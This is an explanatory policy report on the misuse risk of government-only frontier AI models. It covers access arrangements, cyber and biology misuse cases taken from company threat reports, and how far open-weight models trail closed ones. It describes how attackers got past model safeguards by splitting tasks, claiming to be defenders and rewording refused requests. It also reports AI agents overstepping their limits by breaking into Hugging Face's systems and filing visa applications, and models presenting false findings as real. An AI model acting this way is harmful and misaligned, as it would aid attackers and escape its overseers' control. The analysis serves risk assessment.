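# Misuse risk when a government AI lab restricts access to its models

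## What would it mean for only a government to use a frontier AI model?

The risk that people will deliberately use an AI system to do harm depends on what the system can do and who has access to it. The companies that build the most capable systems let almost anyone open an account, and they try to catch the few customers who mean harm. A government could instead build such a system, or take one over, and keep it for official use. Most of the people who might misuse it would then lose access. Cleared staff, public agencies and national leaders would keep theirs, and fewer outsiders could see what they did with it. The choice matters most for biological and cyber attacks, where one capable user could hurt many people.

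### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, fix a program or explain a virology paper, so its developer cannot remove the dangerous uses by leaving out a feature. A model loses its frontier status when better ones appear, so a government that trained one frontier model and then stopped training new ones would soon have an ordinary model.

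Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the default source of such models worldwide. It adds that the leading US labs do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would train cheaper imitations on those models. Customers of those labs use the models through an app or an API, which connects the customer's own software to the model, and the model stays on the developer's computers.

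Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or help a provider detect and block them. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests. Others are outside the model. A separate program screens questions and answers, and the provider investigates suspicious accounts and closes some of them. Once the weights leave the developer's hands, a person with a private copy can run the model without the screening program, has no account for the provider to close, and can train it further until it stops refusing. A customer who uses the model through an API has to find wording that gets past the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking.

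### Four access arrangements

| Arrangement | Who can send requests | Who can see them | Who can cut a user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power, and the customers of any company that hosts one | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, for a private copy; a hosting company, for its own customers |
| Public access with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | The developer, and sometimes the cloud company that resells the model | The developer or reseller |
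| Access for vetted partners | People and organisations that the developer has approved | The developer, unless the model runs on the partner's own network | The developer, within the terms of the contract |
| Government use only | Officials and contractors with authorisation | The agency in charge, plus any inspectors, judges or legislators whom the law admits | The government |

The number of possible users shrinks with each row of the table, while outside oversight first rises and then falls. Nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model. A company that sells public access can see what its customers ask, and it is independent of both them and the police, who normally need a legal demand to get its records. That independence weakens when a partner runs the model on its own machines. It may disappear in a government-only arrangement, since the builder, the user and the supervisor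 could all work for the same state.

Releasing a model's weights is also the only arrangement that a developer cannot reverse. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer a downloaded model to its own customers. Cloud firms from Amazon to smaller specialists compete on price to host such models. A user banned by one host can switch to another or buy hardware to run the model. With public access, the developer can change what it allows at any time, for a single customer or a whole category of requests.

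Partner access can mean little more than a discount on an ordinary service. It can also mean a model that the public cannot use, or one that refuses fewer requests, such as Claude Gov, the version of its model that Anthropic built for US national-security agencies. Where the model runs matters as much as who may use it. In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company whose model runs on a secret network may learn little about what its users ask, even though it built and still owns the model. Such a deployment falls between partner access and government-only use, because officials have a version to themselves while the company still sells related models to everyone else.

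If a government lab trained a frontier model for official use while private companies carried on as before, the public would not lose access to anything. To take frontier models away from the public, the government would also have to buy the private developers, license them or forbid them to sell. Who owns a lab also does not determine who can use its models, since a private company could work only for the state and a state lab could publish its models' weights.

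### Four sources of misuse

Public misuse is deliberate harm by people who reach a model through ordinary consumer or API access. A criminal might use a paid account to write software that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. The category depends on how someone gets access, so it also includes a foreign intelligence officer who signs up under a false name.

The other three sources involve people to whom the state has given access. In insider abuse, an authorised person breaks the employer's rules for private ends. For example, an analyst might have a model search intercepted messages for a former partner's name. Agency misuse occurs when an official body's ordinary work breaks the law or exceeds the body's mandate. A police department with permission to identify suspects in violent crimes might use a model to identify everyone at a peaceful march. No officer gains personally,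 and the supervisors may well approve. State misuse is harmful use that a country's leaders order or approve, such as searching journalists' telephone records for their informants. It may be legal, because leaders can sometimes change the law or obtain a favourable interpretation of it.

A real case can fit more than one category. If an agency head guesses what a president would like and acts without an order, that could count as either agency or state misuse until someone finds out who knew. The categories are still useful because the remedies differ. An employer can dismiss a prying analyst and a court can stop an unlawful programme, but neither may have much power over a head of government.

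US officials have focused mainly on misuse by people outside the government. On 5 November 2026 the Department of Justice announced a task force on AI. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memorandum that created the task force names foreign states, international criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The list does not include US agencies or leaders, although the last category could perhaps cover an official who abused a tool for private ends.

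Theft is not one of the four sources, but it can undo any restriction on access. A spy who copied the weights of a government-only model would give their employer a copy that no one else could monitor or shut down.

Accidents are separate from misuse because nobody intends the harm, as when a hospital relies on a model that gives the wrong dose. Failures by AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision, are also separate. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. By August, OpenAI had described how the agents coordinated, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In a smaller case, agents belonging to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications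 through the State Department's website during tests between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026, citing The New York Times).

The Hugging Face incident would count as misuse only if a person had told the agents to break in. Closing public access would not have prevented it, because the agents were working for their own developer at the time. A government lab would also have to test its agents. It might isolate them better than a company does, or it might make the same mistakes with less chance of outsiders finding out. The incidents of 2026 don't show which would happen. In October, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, rejected the idea that an agent's independence excuses its maker. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk.

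### What governments have built so far

By early December 2026, no government had announced a frontier model it had trained itself. Public bodies have trained general-purpose models that were less capable than the best commercial models of their day. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released the Falcon series, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025, both with published weights. A secret programme elsewhere remains possible, although the computers, electricity and specialist staff it would need are hard to hide.

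The nearest American candidate for a government-only frontier model is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) states that the aim is to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, spoke of an "Internet of Science". Both descriptions suggest shared infrastructure for researchers more than a single powerful model.

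By October 2026 the first year's portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month the department gave 12 of them $159 million in second-phase funding, an average of about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists the subjects of the 12, and each is a tool for a particular science. They include a digital copy of a fusion device, models of RNA structure, the design of microchips for extreme cold, and an assistant for operating particle accelerators. The wider portfolio also includes national-security work, but the department has published less about it.

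Genesis depends on private companies for general-purpose models. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the firms that put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The national laboratories supply research facilities and scientific expertise, while industry supplies computing platforms and models. Project teams typically keep their inventions, and the government receives a right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

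These terms make the frequent comparison with the Manhattan Project a poor fit for Genesis. In that wartime programme, which built the first atomic bombs, the state owned both the plants and the weapons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy more generally.

The Genesis Mission is also short of money. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but Gil told reporters that this was not enough to meet the mission's goals. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft recommended spending at most about $467.8 million on Genesis-related work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

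### The US government's position in late 2026

Private companies train the leading American models, and the government acts as their customer, partner and, to a limited degree, supervisor. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the national security enterprise. In ARI's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group, praised the memorandum's attention to technical talent, secure computing and testing. A state laboratory would need all three, but so does an agency that only wants to use commercial models well.

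Supervision depends mainly on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking, and to give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor and a committee of the company's board then review the results.

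No one can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Its text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. On 3 December the signatories agreed with the administration to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published commitments concern how companies control their own models and do not limit what a government customer may do with them.

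On 4 October Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton to coordinate federal policy on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to submit recommendations. The White House has released few details. Press accounts of the charter, summarised by the Hindustan Times, mention biosecurity, cybersecurity, civil liberties and a possible legal duty on AI labs to report security breaches. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

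These reports do not mention a plan for the state to build or own frontier models. Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that Washington has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and secure computing environments, but it uses this to support a federal role in setting rules, with the models staying in private hands. Ackerman (2026) calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and the R Street Institute argues against it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

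A government-only frontier lab is still a proposal, so there is no record of how one behaves. The evidence comes from partly similar cases: the public's misuse of commercial models, officials' use of those same models, and officials' conduct with older tools that the public could never use, such as surveillance databases.

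## How much serious misuse has come through public access?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of the cases their investigators find. The evidence is most complete for hacking, because attackers who use a commercial model leave a record of their requests on the company's computers. There is much less evidence on biological misuse, because the dangerous work would happen in laboratories that AI companies cannot observe.

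### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of an attack that hackers ran largely through a commercial model. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. In November, Anthropic disclosed the operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

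The group aimed at roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers had written a program that split each attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked like routine security work, and gave them to several copies of Claude. They also told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests.

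Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets, approved the step from finding a weakness to exploiting it, and decided which data to take. In one sequence the company reconstructed, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic inferred this division partly from the pace of the requests, which at times reached several per second.

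The estimate counts every step equally, though ten minutes spent choosing a target and approving a break-in may affect the outcome more than hours of automated scanning. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so the total would omit any work the hackers did with other software or on paper.

The model sometimes gave the hackers passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results. Anthropic calls these false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the tools the model used were free programs that security testers already use.

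The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company closed accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Evidence from the investigation suggested that the hackers had already passed their access to other teams, so closing the accounts may not have ended the spying.

Many outside specialists rejected the claim of autonomy. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) cited some people who thought the company had overstated the incident and others who called the report "made up". Researchers in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) disputed the 90% figure. Experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had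 probably played down the human role, and some suspected a marketing motive. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, argued that the attackers had not invented anything new. Others pointed out that defenders already know how to spot the common tools Claude used.

These objections weaken the 80 to 90 percent figure more than the claim that the attack took place. Anthropic made the sceptics' case easier because its November report contained no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the hackers used, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. A rival company has since described similar behaviour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm. The agents switched between hacking tools and checked their own findings with little supervision. This supports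 the general pattern, but not Anthropic's percentage.

### The threat reports of 2026

The largest published count also comes from Anthropic staff. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company closed for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared each user's activity with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. About 69% of the users had sought help building attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they tended to have the highest scores.

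The share of users who scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered. The 832 accounts are only those for which the company had enough detail, out of a larger number of bans. They do not amount to 832 attacks, because the score adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so a user who wrote working malware but never released it can still score high.

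Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says these are the most notable cases, not typical ones. The users worked with the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. The table lists five of the hacking campaigns, with Anthropic's descriptions of the operators.

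| Campaign | Operators | What they reportedly did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies whom public reporting links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and took mail from at least eight | Rewrote the group's malware whenever security products recognised it |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customer organisations from another firm | Searched for passwords and keys, then extracted data in bulk |
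| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and took student and citizen records | Looked for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, seeking an unreleased Claude model, and failed to get it | Ran reconnaissance and tested weaknesses in parallel |
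| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Helped write a way into websites through an undocumented flaw |

The operators included government spies, students, extortionists and a lone activist, and all of them used AI agents to do work that would once have needed a team. Anthropic concludes that in less than a year, the approach of GTG-1002 spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself.

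Some of these people never opened an account. The activist spent a month using other customers' API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The theft gave them free computing power and made the activity look like the victim's own.

Several of the most troubling users worked for governments, though they also came in through commercial access. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used a single subscription to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a warrant requirement from the part that writes a file on any phone number. The system ran on models inside Mali, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance. Human Rights Watch and the US State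 Department have documented the detention and abduction of critics by Malian security services. The possible harm to people there is at least as serious as the harm from most of the data thefts in the table.

Anthropic also closed 16 accounts that belonged to two units with links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, accounts with links to city police and a state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents. Claude refused one request for a report on suppressing unrest, but when the request was reworded, it wrote guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

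OpenAI's investigators have reported mainly on fraud and propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, counting from its first threat report in February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Most of the evidence came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify their claims about their earnings. The evidence was stronger for a second scam, in which criminals posed as lawyers who recover lost money, because the FBI had publicly warned about it.

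The same report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Most influence operations have reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports relatively small audiences for a fake Israeli institute that praised Russia. A larger case followed on 8 October 2026. Russian operators had set up a false research centre in Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation five, the second-highest level on its impact scale and the highest score it had ever assigned, because politicians in several countries had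 probably commented publicly on its material. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* adds that the operators asked ChatGPT to find events for which they could falsely take credit. Investigators who rely on notes by criminals and propagandists therefore risk repeating false claims.

In May, Google published the most technically striking case of the year, which probably did not involve its own model. Criminals had a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers (a zero-day) and planned to use it on a large scale. The attack bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group told the software's makers, which may have prevented the campaign. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals had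 also made mistakes that probably hindered them.

Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the attack. The code had the textbook style of a language model's output and included an invented severity rating. That is good circumstantial evidence, although a person could have used a model only to tidy up the code.

### New abilities or faster work?

None of the three companies publishes the share of its cases in which AI gave attackers a new ability rather than helping them do familiar things faster or more often. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. Google's investigators found in 2026 that attackers mostly use AI as ordinary customers do, for research and troubleshooting. They also said it had produced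 no breakthrough in propaganda.

By 2026 there were exceptions in hacking, where AI did more than speed up the work. The criminals in Google's report had a working zero-day. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. One of the Chinese-speaking group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month, and the group confirmed some flaws in a major security product in its own test laboratory. Some of the possible zero-days may not be real, since Claude had presented false findings as real ones in 2025. These cases are a handful of the dozens that the companies have described, and the companies chose which cases to publish, so they are weak evidence of how common such discoveries are.

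Skilled people found unknown flaws long before AI could help them, but the ability may well have been new to the people who gained it through AI. Two of the Chinese-speaking operators were still students. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so a user with modest skills could cause nearly as much concern as an expert. Guru and colleagues calculated the score themselves, and it measures how worrying an account looked, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

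Speed and scale can also turn a familiar crime into a more serious one. The Russian-speaking spies had AI agents test their malware against antivirus products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they identified a new malicious program, because the attackers had to build another. Anthropic argues that this advantage is disappearing, "at least in theory". In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people on dating apps that promised human partners. Without AI, a fraud of this size would have needed a very large staff.

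### Biology: one trial and a few suspicious accounts

The most direct test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people in the AI group and five in the internet group.

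With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation from the four and five successes can't rule out that AI cut the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model that had more data because it included results from the individual tasks. They estimated uplift at about 1.4 times per task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the interval also includes a modest loss and a much larger gain.

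Even a modest benefit per task could matter, because someone making a weapon has to get every step right. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.4, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high. The trial's completion rates showed no sign of such a gain, but they could not quite rule it out.

The trial cannot settle what the models of 2026 add, because its participants used older models and developers have since released much better ones. It also tested only novices, and a model that does little for a beginner could still save a trained virologist months. Anthropic says its tests of models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed they could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance for its current models. Repeating the trial with 2026 models or with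 trained biologists would be more informative.

Anthropic's system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, use two thresholds for this danger. CB-1 covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Treating a threshold as reached means applying the stronger safeguards, which a company can do without proof that a beginner could build a weapon, so Anthropic's view of CB-1 is compatible with the trial. Anthropic makes the judgement itself, mostly from tests of what a model knows and can do, and these tests cannot show what a person would manage to do in a laboratory.

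Evidence of actual use is even scarcer. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biologists using Claude in ways that could support weapons work, and it believed no company had published such evidence before. In one case, in May, a safeguard blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be done at a military institute, was on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through an online platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The platform later sent sensitive questions to other companies' models that were more likely to answer them.

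A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, the newer Opus 5 model took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The safeguards let the request through because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker. The last two cases involved toxins. The safeguards hardly interfered with either, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were scientists working on new compounds that could become medicines.

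None of the five cases is clearly public misuse, since Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they meant to hurt anyone. The company also searched 30 days of activity it linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent attack, but they show that people who work on dangerous viruses wanted access to American frontier models and took trouble to hide who they were.

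### What self-reported cases can show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose which cases to publish, and few outsiders can inspect the underlying records. The companies have reasons to exaggerate misuse, since a dramatic case makes a model look powerful and a security team look alert. They also have reasons to play it down, since a missed attack is embarrassing. After Anthropic's September report, a user on X, quoted in The National (2026), complained of "more stuff that cannot be verified". That is fair about much of the detail, but some cases have independent support. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described one of the methods the Russian-speaking spies used, and the FBI's warnings match OpenAI's account of the fake lawyers.

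The 2026 threat reports also contain more details that outsiders can check than Anthropic's 2025 report did. For several campaigns, Anthropic published addresses, domain names and file names that security teams can search for in their own systems. A match would confirm that the attack took place, but not how much of the work Claude did, since only Anthropic has the conversations.

Misuse that nobody noticed is missing from the public record, and there are good reasons to think that some exists. Google found its zero-day by examining the criminals' code, and nobody has publicly identified the model that helped write it. The company that runs that model may not know it was used. Attackers who use stolen keys look like ordinary customers. Some of the virologists' platform traffic went through a service that kept no record of its content. The Chinese police effort against critics also used models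 on its own computers, where no provider would see the requests.

The published numbers are therefore a minimum count of cases, and they are of little use for judging trends. The number of dangerous users Anthropic finds could rise next year because more people attack, its detection improves, or it has more customers. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the 832 accounts without the total numbers of users and bans.

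By early December 2026, there was no confirmed case of AI helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack that caused mass casualties. The documented harms are stolen data, extortion, fraud, propaganda and surveillance. Such an attack would usually be noticed, but AI's role in it might go undetected, because investigators would need the attacker's devices or a provider's records to establish it.

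Four years without such an attack is only limited evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT, the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass audience, came out in November 2022. If attacks happened at random at a steady average of three every four years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that period. The absence of attacks is therefore strong evidence only against rates higher than that. If only the models of 2026 are good enough to make a difference, there is one year of evidence, which by the same reasoning rules out little below an average of three attacks a year. Biological attacks with mass casualties were also very rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if AI had raised the danger considerably.

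## How much of that misuse would closing public access prevent?

Closing public access to American frontier models would end the misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google find on their own services. It would not prevent all the harm from that misuse, because many attackers could switch to a model that anyone can download. Some might reach the restricted model anyway, as outsiders did with one of Anthropic's models in April 2026. Closure would also take the best models away from people who find and fix security flaws, unless the government made an exception for them.

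### Switching to open-weight models

How much attackers would lose by switching to open-weight models depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap in score was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Its running list of studies, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months for October 2025.

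A general score is only a rough guide to hacking ability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short exercises. The easiest suited a technically trained beginner and the hardest a specialist with ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a Claude model that was five months older.

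AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks with built-in weaknesses where a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps, as an intruder would. On a range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest hacking models even when it came out. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence than the exercises because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall on a range because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

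AISI estimated from these results that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested between January and September 2025. The estimate compares GLM-5.2 with closed models from February and earlier. In April, Anthropic and OpenAI produced models with some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

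Open-weight models had not fully caught up with closed ones by the autumn. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already judged GLM-5.2 weaker at hacking than models the public could use, such as Claude Opus 4.8. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

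| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's 2024 report | Various | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

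AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the table cannot show whether the lag in hacking shrank and then grew again. It does suggest that attackers limited to open-weight models in 2026 would have been about half a year behind.

A half-year delay would make little difference to much of the misuse in the companies' threat reports. A romance scam needs fluent messages in the victim's language, and open-weight models could write those well before 2026. Almost all the operations in Anthropic's September report used models less capable than the company's best. The GTG-1002 hackers were operating in September 2025, two months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's range. If the range is a fair guide, a similar group could now run such a campaign on its own computers, where Anthropic couldn't detect it.

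Open-weight models have also done well in tests closer to real attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report, describes a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives in simulated company networks, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where a model had to use one company's network to reach another's, with the OpenAI model meeting 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's meeting 21. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and $17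 to $46 with OpenAI's.

### Why the benefit is mostly a delay

Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models gain it in June. Closing public access would prevent criminals from renting that ability from an American company during those five months. After June, they could get it from open-weight models anyway, although closed models would by then have new abilities. The public would stay about five months behind as long as both kinds of developer kept up their pace.

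Over three years, a five-month delay cuts the time the public has the ability by about 14%. The delay prevents a larger share of the misuse if the danger is greatest at the start, for example because defenders need a few months to fix the flaws that a new model can find. It prevents a smaller share if the ability stays dangerous for decades, as knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible might.

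The delay also matters more when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means closed models can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open-weight ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the difference was probably larger for part of 2026.

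Closure might lengthen the lag by making American models harder for rivals to copy. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and the news site The Decoder raises it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weaker results in hacking. It is uncertain how much the leading Chinese models depend on distillation, and Chinese companies have large research staffs, so it would be unwise to count on this effect.

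The public would fall steadily further behind only if other developers also stopped releasing strong models. The US government could forbid American companies to publish weights, but the open-weight models closest to the frontier in hacking are Chinese, and an American order would not bind Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The US has not yet restricted open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not so far cover them. If China and the US both banned new releases, people would keep the copies they had already downloaded, so the public would stay at the level of the last release and fall a month further behind every month.

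### Restricted models and tools that got out

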